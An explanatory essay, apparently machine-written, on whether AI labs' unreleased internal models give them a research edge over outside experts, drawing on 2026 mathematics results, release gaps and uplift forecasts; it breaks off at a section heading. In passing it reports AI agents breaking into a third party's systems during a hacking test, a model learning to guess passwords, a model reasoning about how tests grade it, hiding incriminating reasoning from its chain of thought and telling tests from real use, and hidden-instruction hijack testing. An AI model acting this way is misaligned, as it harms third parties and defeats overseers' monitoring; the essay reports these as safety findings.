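# Do AI Labs' Internal Models Give Them a Research Advantage over Outside Experts?

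## What an internal model is and how it differs from a released one

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Nobody outside the company could use the model that found the proof.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model behind its proof as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, which the company had put on sale five days earlier. Astra is a *public model*, one that anyone can use, usually for a fee, through an app or a programming interface (the channel by which other software sends requests to the model). The model behind the proof was an *internal model*, meaning a model, or a version of one, that a lab's staff can use but the public cannot.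 Some developers instead publish a model's weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can run, study and modify it. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with R1 in January 2025, which makes R1 an *open-weight model*.

### From training to retirement

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. This is done partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

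During training, the lab saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, each of which is a working model that staff can use before training ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 uses the word "snapshot" instead. A system card is the report on safety and abilities that a lab publishes with a model. Successive checkpoints can differ greatly. In February 2026 OpenAI staff tried an unfinished model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the model could already solve two. As training continued, later checkpoints solved at least three more by the staff's own estimate, two of them only two days apart.

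Internal use often begins well before a model is ready for sale. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes this as the company's first such review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a longer sequence: encrypted checkpoints, alignment tests (tests of whether the model stays within what its operators intend) that Astra had to pass before internal use, and a first period of restricted use before most staff could have it as a coding agent. An internal model may therefore be available to only a few dozen people at first and to the whole company a week later.

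A lab may hold a model back for commercial reasons as well as out of caution. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors. Its example is Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and kept for its own engineers.

Safety testing runs alongside these stages and can interrupt them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped some training for two weeks, and held back some larger training runs for longer, after AI agents broke into a third party's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Labs do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house and gave outside evaluators various versions of the model, some without the training that teaches it to avoid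 harm.

Release tends to come in steps. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, and it never put the model on general sale. On June 9 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, only a handful of organizations could use such a model. Since then Anthropic has sold each model of this class in two configurations with identical weights. The Fable configuration is for everyone and blocks requests in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity, while the Mythos configuration relaxes those blocks for vetted users. A model that only selected partners can use still counts as internal because the public cannot use it, but a few outsiders share the lab's head start. According to Denar's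 *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, partners had Fable 5.2 for some time before its release in November 2026.

The *release gap* is the time between a model's first use inside the lab and its public release. If staff start using a model in February and customers get it in June, the gap is four months. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so its release gap has no end date. The *capability gap* is how much better the best internal model performs than the best public model on a given date. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's capability gap was the difference in performance between Astra and the model that solved Navier–Stokes. Releasing a model does not close the capability gap if a stronger one is already in training. OpenAI had been training the newer model since August 28, six days before it released Astra.

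Retirement makes a released model internal again. Companies withdraw old models because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its released models, and of all models with significant internal use from then on, for as long as the company exists. It acknowledged that retirement restricts research on past models. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process under these commitments. Outside researchers who want to repeat an experiment on a retired model need the company to restore access.

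### What staff can do that customers cannot

Lab staff and paying customers have different kinds of access to a model even on the day it is released, when the public version and the lab's copy may have the same weights.

The most obvious difference is that lab staff have newer checkpoints, which let them attempt problems the public model can't solve. Staff can also use a series of checkpoints to find when in training an ability first appeared, such as proving a given theorem, and then investigate what changed. Customers can't do this because they have access only to the finished model.

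Staff can also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the released product's safeguards or refusals, to measure what a model could do in the wrong hands. Anthropic used the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 to test how well the model could run an influence campaign against simulated targets. An outsider who runs a similar test on the public version may be measuring a different model. When Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether hidden instructions could hijack Fable 5.1 during coding work, Anthropic's safeguards passed so many requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, that Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

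Most customers never notice this. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions the public model performed about as well as the restricted one. The restrictions cover only a few fields, but AI research is one of them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when users asked the June version for help with building frontier language models, it gave less effective help instead of refusing. This was done through altered prompts and adjustments to the model, which users could not see. A customer who studied AI systems with Fable 5 in June could therefore have underrated the model. By September Anthropic was sending requests related to AI research to Claude Opus 5 instead.

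Current models write out reasoning before they answer, and a user can pay for better results by letting them write for longer or by running many copies at once. Both use more *compute*, the computing power that a lab spends on training or running a model. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a short chunk of text), so a run that writes a billion tokens costs a customer $40,000. Making use of that much text requires a *harness*, software that calls one or more models many times, splits up the work and checks the answers. The harness and the model can come from different organizations. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and reported that it had run an unreleased Anthropic model inside its own harness.

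This scale makes research such as large proof-checking projects possible. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents, copies of the model working on their own with software tools, took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Fable 5.2 is now public and no rule forbids outsiders from attempting a run like that, but most lack the money and the harness for it.

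Customers usually cannot buy access to a model's raw reasoning text, known as its chain of thought. They typically see the answer and perhaps a condensed version of the reasoning, whereas OpenAI monitors everything Astra writes on its way to an answer, including its chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers could use this text to study how the model reasons about the way a test will grade it, which they call metagaming. This access may be becoming somewhat less useful, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it writes there.

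Because the lab holds the weights, its researchers can also record the model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Anthropic's researchers did this with Mythos 5.1 and found signs that it distinguished tests from real use in cases where its written reasoning did not mention a test. A customer who can read only the model's text could not have found this. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) reports that some of the AI researchers interviewed had dropped projects because they could not get enough access to suitable models. Outsiders can study the internal activity of open-weight models, but not of the strongest closed ones.

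A lab can also retrain its models. Some vendors let customers fine-tune a model, or train it a little further on their own examples, but only the lab can change what went into the original training and run it again to test what caused a behavior. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some practice tasks in which the model operated a computer had accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords, and that the behavior had spread to other computer tasks. The company audited all the tasks and removed the faulty ones from later runs. An outsider might have noticed the password-guessing but could not have traced it to those tasks or trained a model without them.

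The last difference is knowledge of the training data. Lab staff can search the data for a theorem before they credit the model with discovering it. The published descriptions give little detail. OpenAI states in the Astra system card that it trained the model on "diverse datasets". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's sources by type, including web crawling, licensing, human annotation and the company's own products. A mathematician could not learn from either description whether a particular manuscript was in the training data.

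Such a search looks for *contamination*, the presence of a test problem or its answer in a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. *Provenance* is broader: it concerns where the ideas in a model's output came from, including whose work was in its training data. It is harder to establish, even for the lab. Two mathematicians working on closely related problems had used OpenAI's products before the Navier–Stokes announcement. OpenAI stated that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the mathematicians' work before it was public. It thought it unlikely that anonymized data from their use had helped to improve its models, but could not rule this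 out.

### Three questions about the advantage

Whether all this gives the labs an advantage depends on which advantage one means, and the Navier–Stokes case contains three.

The number of discoveries made with a model also depends on the people, the money and the earlier mathematics behind them. OpenAI solved the prize problem with a model that others lacked, but 12 hours before its announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had made public several related results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that he obtained them with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using a variety of AI models, including OpenAI's. Both teams relied heavily on methods that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed without AI.

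A secret model can produce a result that anyone can test. OpenAI published its proof in *Lean*, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own formal language, so a skeptic can run the check without access to the model. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant to prove. Where no formal proof exists, experts have to check the result, and it matters whether they provide *independent verification*, a check by people whom the claimant neither chose nor controls. OpenAI at first believed its answer to the second First Proof problem was probably right, but changed its mind after the official commentary on the problems and further analysis by other mathematicians.

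OpenAI's announcement also contains statements about how much stronger the new model is than Astra, how the agents worked and what they had access to. These statements could all be wrong even if the Lean proof is flawless. Testing them requires the training records or *reproduction*, which means getting the same result again by running the same or an equivalent model. For example, Anthropic reproduced its work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which took an earlier research version of Claude 11 days and the Fable 5.2 agents 30 hours. Now that Fable 5.2 is on sale, an outsider with enough money could try to reproduce it too. In September 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for Navier–Stokes.

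## The case that internal models give labs a decisive advantage

People who think the labs' advantage is decisive expect results like the Navier–Stokes proof to become routine and everyone outside the labs to fall further behind. Their argument starts with the release gap, during which a lab can use its internal model for any research it likes, including research on the next model.

### A head start that feeds itself

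Ashwin Acharya, an independent researcher, and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made this case in their 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. Their main concern was that spies would steal unreleased models or that saboteurs would tamper with them. The worry about theft depends on how much a lead of a few months matters. A rival state that stole each model only after its release would always trail, so to catch up it would have to steal a model while the company was still developing it.

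They argue that a company can use an unreleased model to help develop its successor. When the essay appeared, OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 and was holding back a different model, which had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. During a gap like this, the withheld model can write code, generate training data, help design reward models (the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning) and look for ways to make training more efficient. The successor then arrives sooner and helps more with the model after it, while a competitor that waits for each release starts each cycle late. On this argument, the better a model is at research, the more reason a company has to keep it from competitors.

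In 2025 this loop was mostly a forecast. Acharya and Delaney pointed out that Google generated over 25% of its new code with AI, but that share is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research, since writing code is only part of the work. They also cited a finding by METR, an organization that tests AI models' abilities, that GPT-5 had about even odds of completing on its own a software task that takes a skilled person around two hours. Models can now complete much longer tasks, which strengthens this step of the argument.

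Their prediction that companies might never release some important systems has partly come true, since the public got Fable 5 but never got Mythos Preview.

### Why the same delay could cost more each year

Acharya and Delaney did not estimate the size of the advantage. Cleo Nardo tried to in *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post of July 1, 2026. Nardo wants outside safety researchers, auditors and their funders to have the same models as lab staff, and leaves the general public, governments and weaker labs out of the argument.

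The estimate is based on uplift, which is how many times faster research goes with a model than without one. Nardo expects the best public models to trail the best internal ones by about 3 to 6 months, so outsiders would get the uplift that lab staff had 3 to 6 months earlier. The labs' advantage is the staff's current uplift divided by the outsiders' uplift.

If uplift grows exponentially, a fixed lag keeps outsiders behind by a constant factor. For example, if uplift doubles every six months and outsiders lag by six months, labs always have twice the uplift that outsiders do. Nardo instead assumes superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, as it would if Acharya and Delaney's loop took hold. The same lag would then put outsiders further behind each year.

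Nardo illustrates the effect with figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress. The last column of the table below is the staff's uplift divided by the outsiders'.

| Date | Forecast stage of AI | Uplift for lab staff | Uplift with a 3-month lag | Uplift with a 6-month lag | Labs' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | Automates coding | 2.8x | about 2x | about 1.5x | 1.4x to 1.9x |
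| February 2029 | Outperforms top experts | 84x | 9x | 3.3x | 9x to 25x |
| May 2029 | Superintelligence | 1,700x | 84x | 9x | 20x to 190x |

Nardo summarizes this as a difference that might grow from 2x to 60x. The post gives no calculation for either number, but 2x is close to the upper figure for June 2028, and 60x is between the two figures for May 2029. If the estimate is right, equal access might help outside organizations more than a tenfold increase in staff would.

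The lag between internal and public access is the safest of the assumptions. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview three and a half months before customers got Fable 5, which is within the assumed range. Nardo expects lags to lengthen because governments will be more involved in release decisions and stronger models will need more vetting, although the labs' need for revenue gives them a reason to release sooner.

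The shape of the growth curve matters most to the result and has the least support. In the forecast, uplift rises about 1.4-fold between March and June 2028 and 20-fold between February and May 2029. Nobody has observed growth like that, and the 60x result depends on it. If uplift kept growing at the 2028 pace, the labs' advantage would stay below 2x.

The forecast also covers only software research. Nardo concedes that the table overstates the gap, because outsiders will concentrate on fields where models help less. Even a large difference between two models might not change the pace of policy work or conceptual research much.

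Another simplification makes the estimate too low. The calculation treats a public model as the lab's own model from a few months before, but customers get it with safeguards attached. Nardo did not expect these to matter much, having seen no complaints from outside safety researchers. Some readers then reported problems in the comments. One wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had recently been a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems. A researcher at Forethought, an organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, had run into blocks while asking Fable to review documents. But another reader had used Fable for about two million tokens of work on small neural networks, in carefully neutral language, without any trouble. How much the safeguards hinder outside researchers seems to depend heavily on the topic and perhaps on the wording.

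Access for testing does not make up for this. METR received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards so that it could evaluate the model before release. Nardo is concerned with whether such organizations can use the best models to speed up their own research, and as far as Nardo knew, they could not.

One commenter doubted that even lab employees would all share the advantage. Only one company can be in the lead, so most safety researchers at AI companies will probably be working elsewhere when it matters most. The leading company might also restrict its best model to a shrinking group of its staff. If the commenter is right, perhaps a few hundred people would have the decisive advantage, and the rest of the industry would be in nearly the same position as universities.

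### The mathematicians' version

Mathematicians based their case on results they had already seen internal models reach first, rather than on a forecast. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. By August, an internal version of Astra had solved ten more major open problems. On October 6, OpenAI published its internal models' solutions to 377 hard problems.

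The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton responded that it did not endorse testing the hardest problems with proprietary models that the rest of the field cannot use. In late October, Oxford mathematicians Ben Green and Jon Keating convened a meeting in London at the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026), the audience filled the lecture hall and more than 750 people followed online. Green told the audience that a golden age of mathematics was possible but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat.

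Infobae, an Argentine news site, summarized The Observer's account of the speakers' remarks. Martin Bridson is president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the Millennium Prize problems. He feared that companies would eventually hoard knowledge behind paywalls, so that people could understand a piece of research only by paying for a chatbot. He accepted that intellectual property deserves protection and that some secrets are legitimate, such as a technique for breaking the encryption that protects online commerce, but he strongly objected to private ownership of fundamental knowledge.

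Bridson compared the models to CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a research board advised by scientific committees decides who may use the machine. He asked why AI companies should make that choice for their own instruments, and by what criteria. The comparison is imperfect because governments pay for CERN while private investors pay for the models, but it does capture what is unusual about the situation. Physicists who are refused time on the collider have at least put their case to other physicists, whereas a mathematician who wants an internal model can only ask the company.

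Martin Hairer, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, argued at the meeting that open-weight models, which no company can take away, are not an adequate alternative because they do not compete with the most advanced models. He called it an enormous problem that two American companies would control one of the main tools of research. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London added that mathematicians in most countries could not apply for the access that the companies were starting to fund. No institution in Romania, where she was born, was eligible.

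The mathematician Terence Tao raised a different point in an interview with The Observer the month before. Anthropic pays mathematicians to write up and formalize solutions that its models have found, so the company chooses who writes the paper. The writer decides which ideas to explain and whose earlier work to credit, so the lab has some influence over what other mathematicians learn from a proof, even one that anybody can check.

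Tao also worried about how the labs' speed affects other researchers' habits. On September 9, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, a programmer's blog (Willison 2026) quoted him as writing that a mere rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has had time to develop. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. That would hurt outsiders most, because they depend on one another's ideas and have no internal model to use instead.

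These complaints predate the autumn's results. In April, the mathematician Williamson (2026), in *Human-machine mathematical collaboration with modern AI*, described unequal access to models and compute as a threat to the "fundamental democracy of mathematics". In June, 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration, which hundreds of mathematicians signed. According to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, its drafters feared that hiring and funding would favor AI use, leaving out people who lack access or refuse to depend on AI companies, and that questions suited to AI would crowd out others. Scholarly Futures' *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* raises a similar concern about the life sciences, saying that the best models, tools and compute reach only a select few researchers,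 often those inside the labs.

Hairer's point depends on the capability gap, so it would lose its force if open-weight models caught up. The objections from Bridson and Tao would still apply even if the gap were small, because a company that owns a model can still refuse people access and choose who writes up the results. These objections are evidence that the labs have power over the field, but it is harder to establish that lab staff also have a decisive edge in research. The Royal Society meeting ended without an agreed response to either issue, a joint statement, or a date for further talks with the companies.

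### What would have to be true

The advantage is decisive only if internal models solve problems that the best public model cannot solve at any realistic price. A long list of problems solved by internal models is weak evidence for this, since a public model might have solved many of them too. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable, a public model, had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Although the result came from an insider, the gap between internal and public models does not obviously explain it.

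For the advantage to be decisive, outside experts must also be unable to make up for a weaker model with skill. An expert can often get more from a weaker model than a novice gets from a stronger one, by choosing a promising approach and noticing a bad step early. This works only while the expert knows something the model does not. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* reports that 42 fellows and foreign members of the society signed a letter in September stating that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were working at the level of the top human mathematicians in many areas of the subject. If they are right, experts can add less than they used to.

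Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" at mathematicians' work very soon. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians Understanding AI interviewed that month disagreed and expected models to keep complementing human talent. The interviews took place before the Navier–Stokes proof.

Finally, the argument depends on labs not releasing their best models quickly. One reader of Nardo's post asked how companies could keep their revenue growing if they stopped selling better models. Nardo answered that they might rely on wider use of existing models, show new ones privately to investors, or take government money. Still, Nardo put the chance that the models of mid-2026 would be the last generation on general sale at about 10%. Nardo thought it more likely than not, however, that once labs had AI that does research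 better than people do, they would keep it off general sale until they had built superintelligence.

Labs have continued to release their models so far. OpenAI put Astra on sale about a month after announcing the ten solutions from its internal version. But labs could justify slower releases on safety grounds, and Acharya and Delaney themselves saw value in an "adaptation buffer", a period in which security firms could use a new model to repair software before attackers had access to the model.

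The faster uplift grows, the quicker a release has to be. A one-month delay would put outsiders about 12% behind at the growth rate Nardo's table gives for spring 2028, and behind by a factor of 2.7 at the rate it gives for spring 2029.

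## The case that the advantage is small or short-lived

Skeptics accept that internal models are ahead but doubt that this gives labs much of a research advantage. A company earns little from a model its customers can't use, and they may buy a rival's if the company waits too long to release its own, so outsiders get something nearly as good within months. Outside experts also know their own fields well and far outnumber the labs' researchers.

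### Competition and inside information

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates part of the labs' lead. Buck, who drafted it, compares the private information that comes with a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to a crystal ball that shows everything Buck would know some number of months from now. Buck guesses that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the ball saw 2.5 months ahead, which is close to the median answer of the lab employees Buck had asked.

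The figure would probably be higher for most people. Buck talks to lab researchers all the time and occasionally hears leaks, so someone without those contacts would gain more from joining a lab. The estimate also covers only information, and Buck counts use of the newest models as a separate advantage.

Employees learn less than one might expect, partly because they see only their own company's secrets and the interesting ones may belong to a competitor. Of the things they do learn, Buck ranks how companies train their models to behave well as the most important for safety. For example, little is public about how labs do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Some employees Buck knows had moderately changed their views on the risks because of inside information, while others said it had made little difference.

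The second advantage is early knowledge of what new models can do, and Buck thinks competition has shortened this lead. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and it kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Buck doubts the company could hold back a leading model for seven months now. Even for Mythos Preview, Anthropic published test results within weeks of giving the model to its staff.

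Buck argues that the labs can't have many important technical secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones even though open-weight developers have less compute and worse data. The labs have had some, such as the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before DeepMind published them. But the important secrets on Buck's list are now largely public.

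Readers of Buck and Anders disputed the open-weight comparison. One argued that open-weight developers concentrate on coding and agent tasks, so their models are much further behind on other tasks. This reader also argued that these developers do less to keep test questions out of the training data, which inflates their models' scores. Another reader believed that labs had kept many trade secrets and could not reconcile this with how close the open models seemed to be. Perhaps the open models relied more on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) than Buck thought, or were weaker than they looked, or the secrets did not matter much. If distillation explains the small gap, open-weight models are close because the labs release their own models, and they would fall behind if the labs stopped doing so.

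The most damaging reply was that a lab's employees learn things by running their own experiments that nobody could learn from the lab's documents, however complete. A crystal ball would not provide that experience, so 2.5 months understates the advantage of working at a lab. But working at a lab can also mislead people. Employees who are sure they have the secret to some ability may ignore outside research, much as established companies have dismissed start-ups.

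### What experts can do with a public model

Ernest Ryu, a former UCLA mathematics professor who works at OpenAI, spent more than 40 hours on a 42-year-old open problem about Nesterov's method, a standard optimization technique, and made no progress. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he then solved it with ChatGPT in twelve hours over three evenings, catching its errors and steering it toward promising ideas. Ryu and his colleague Sébastien Bubeck concluded that expertise matters more than ever, since non-mathematicians who post long AI-written proofs online are usually wrong.

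Meta has since tried something similar on a larger scale. Its *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026) presents six papers that mathematicians wrote with Meta's Muse Spark model, five of which answer previously open questions. The mathematicians used the ordinary chat window at meta.ai, with "Thinking" mode on and no special harness. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) compares this work with the hundreds of internal-model results that OpenAI published four days later.

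Aykut Arslan's paper is about fitting an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, through random points in a space with many dimensions. In *d* dimensions, an exact fit very probably exists for up to about *d*²/4 points and almost certainly doesn't for more. Muse Spark helped develop and revise the proof strategies under Arslan's guidance. Four other mathematicians, Babak Modami, Alexander Roitershtein, Mark Sepanski and Grigory Sokolov, checked and refined the arguments.

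Leonard Dinh proved that certain waves, in a model inspired by laser physics, must collapse within a finite time, settling a question open since 2015. Dinh chose the problem and supplied the key ideas, while the AI model worked through calculations and tested possible arguments. Fazel Hadadifard and Salem Selim reviewed the paper.

Joseph Phillip Brennan and Milana Golich disproved a 2024 conjecture about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The conjecture was that every finite semiabelian group is also monomial. Andres Barei and John Portin reviewed their paper. Amar Ujala's *क्या अब AI हल करेगा गणित की अनसुलझी पहेलियां?*, a Hindi news article, reports that the counterexample is a group with 384 elements and that Muse Spark wrote the program that found it.

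Muse Spark's share of the work varied by paper. Amar Ujala reports that the model drafted the three main technical sections of a paper connecting number theory with string theory, and that the researchers then checked and refined them. The other two papers are about optimization and a kind of algebra inspired by biology.

This is good evidence that specialists can produce publishable research with a public model and no harness, but weaker evidence that the labs' advantage is small. The mathematicians had a second group of experts to review their work, which few customers have. Meta describes the reviewers of the ellipsoid paper as part of its own team, so they did not provide independent verification. The project also took several months to produce six papers, and no one tested how much faster the same mathematicians would have worked with a stronger internal model.

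The labs were not always first, either. Three other groups posted papers on the ellipsoid problem in August 2026. Misiakiewicz and Wen had already proved the same threshold, and Koehler and Sohn had a more general result.

Choosing which problems to give a model also takes skill. Marcus's *Two critical updates re* reports that Alpöge of Anthropic used the public Claude Fable to reproduce about half of the ten results from OpenAI's internal version of Astra within 24 hours of their announcement. Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, suspected that OpenAI's real achievement was finding out which open problems could be solved by this kind of search. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* notes that both Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol had proved one of the ten in an ordinary chat window. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*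 reports that in the spring a mathematician got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce an internal model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

If public models could have found these results all along, outsiders missed them mainly because they hadn't tried the models on these problems. But it is easier to know what to try once someone has announced the answer. Alpöge knew which ten problems were worth a day's work, whereas OpenAI had to find them among an unknown number of failures. When OpenAI later gave a newer internal model roughly 4,000 problems, it got results on about a tenth of them. An outside expert might choose problems with a higher success rate, but a lab can afford to run its model on thousands without selecting them first.

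### Strength in numbers

A small group with a strong model may still do less than a large group with a weaker one. Suppose a lab has 500 researchers and its internal model speeds up their work twice as much as public models speed up everyone else's. Those 500 would match 1,000 outsiders. Even if the ratio were 60, Nardo's estimate for 2029, they would match 30,000. By comparison, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a program that offers 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models.

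This arithmetic assumes that a better model only makes people faster. If a problem is beyond the public model, having more people use it may not help. The comparison also counts only humans, although a lab can run copies of its model as additional researchers. OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes.

Outsiders can also build on what the labs publish. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within a few days of one influential AI result. OpenAI lists five papers that followed its disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In one of them, Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov showed that another famous conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, is false for the real numbers. Others applied the ideas to theoretical computer science. The internal model found the first counterexample, but researchers elsewhere did much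 of the work of applying its ideas to other problems.

A published proof is less useful when people can't follow it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

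### Why labs publish results from models they keep

When OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, it explained that it wanted people to know how fast AI is advancing and what its next models might be able to do. In February, when it published its First Proof attempts, it had said that it was excited to offer the new capabilities "in future public models". In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October results, OpenAI again said that it is working to release the model responsibly, and that testing it on mathematics is part of developing tools for scientists. It also plans to pay for workshops and conferences where people can study the major results.

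On this view, an announcement is early notice of something everyone will soon have, as it was with Astra. The view also suits a company that wants to impress customers and investors. Marcus called OpenAI's public statements better marketing than science and pointed to the competitive pressure on the company. A company may want both to give early notice and to impress, and competition is also supposed to make it keep its promise of wider access.

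After mathematicians criticized the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI set up an independent advisory group to help review and share new results. According to NPR, the company said the group would not advise it on the pace of its internal work on mathematics.

### Does it matter who is first?

The main objection to this case is that even a short lag can decide who makes a discovery. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent almost a year on their related problems. On September 1, OpenAI heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems and set its agents to work. The agents had a solution about 88 hours later. Astra went on sale during that time, too late to help anyone outside the company compete.

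OpenAI took broadly the same approach that Buckmaster and Alpöge had chosen, which Buckmaster said almost nobody else was working on. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* says the company broke an academic norm that a mathematician who hears of a colleague's promising early results should not race to finish the work first. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a long head start because they knew the field and chose the right question, but it was not enough to keep them ahead.

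Defenders of the small-advantage view can reply that being first matters more for credit than for knowledge. The theorem is the same whoever proves it, and a delay of a few weeks does the field very little harm. Some of OpenAI's critics have made a point that supports this reply. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) quotes a letter, signed by 25 Fields medalists in September, that described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. If the medalists are right, much of the important work on Navier–Stokes remains to be done, and outsiders can do it without an internal model.

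But how people reach an answer can affect what they learn. In a CNN report carried by KSL, Terence Tao compared the Navier–Stokes result to skipping from the first ten minutes of a film to the last ten, which resolves the plot but loses most of the value. Credit also affects knowledge indirectly, because it helps decide who gets jobs and grants, and so who can keep doing research.

The reply is weakest for research on AI itself. A lab that discovers a better way to train models can use it immediately and keep it secret, so only that lab benefits until others discover it.

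### Where the case could fail

This view depends first on several companies staying close to each other in AI capabilities. Buck and Anders expect the insiders' information advantage to shrink in the near term and then perhaps grow much larger. If one company's AI speeds up its own research enough to put it clearly ahead, that company will be under less pressure to release its best models. Buck warns that information would also matter more then, and that being two months behind might make much of an outsider's research irrelevant.

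The pace of progress matters as much as the length of the lag. Nardo's lag of three to six months is not far from Buck's 2.5 months for information, so most of the disagreement is about how large an advantage a few months gives. If public models trailed by 2.5 months, outsiders would be behind by a factor of about 1.3 at the growth rate Nardo's table gives for spring 2028, and about 12 at the rate for spring 2029.

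Experts must also keep adding something the model lacks, as Ryu and Dinh did. Finally, labs have to keep publishing, and their record is already mixed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on October 26 OpenAI released two further solutions to long-standing problems but withheld a third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five physicists was deciding what to do with the proof and wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Until then, mathematicians outside the committee could not study the announced proof.

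## How far internal models are ahead of public ones

Both sides of this dispute rely on an estimate of the release gap, the number of months by which public models trail internal ones. The capability gap is the difference in performance between them, and either gap can change without the other. If a lab keeps to its usual release schedule while its models improve twice as fast, the release gap stays the same and the capability gap doubles.

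### Why outsiders can't measure either gap

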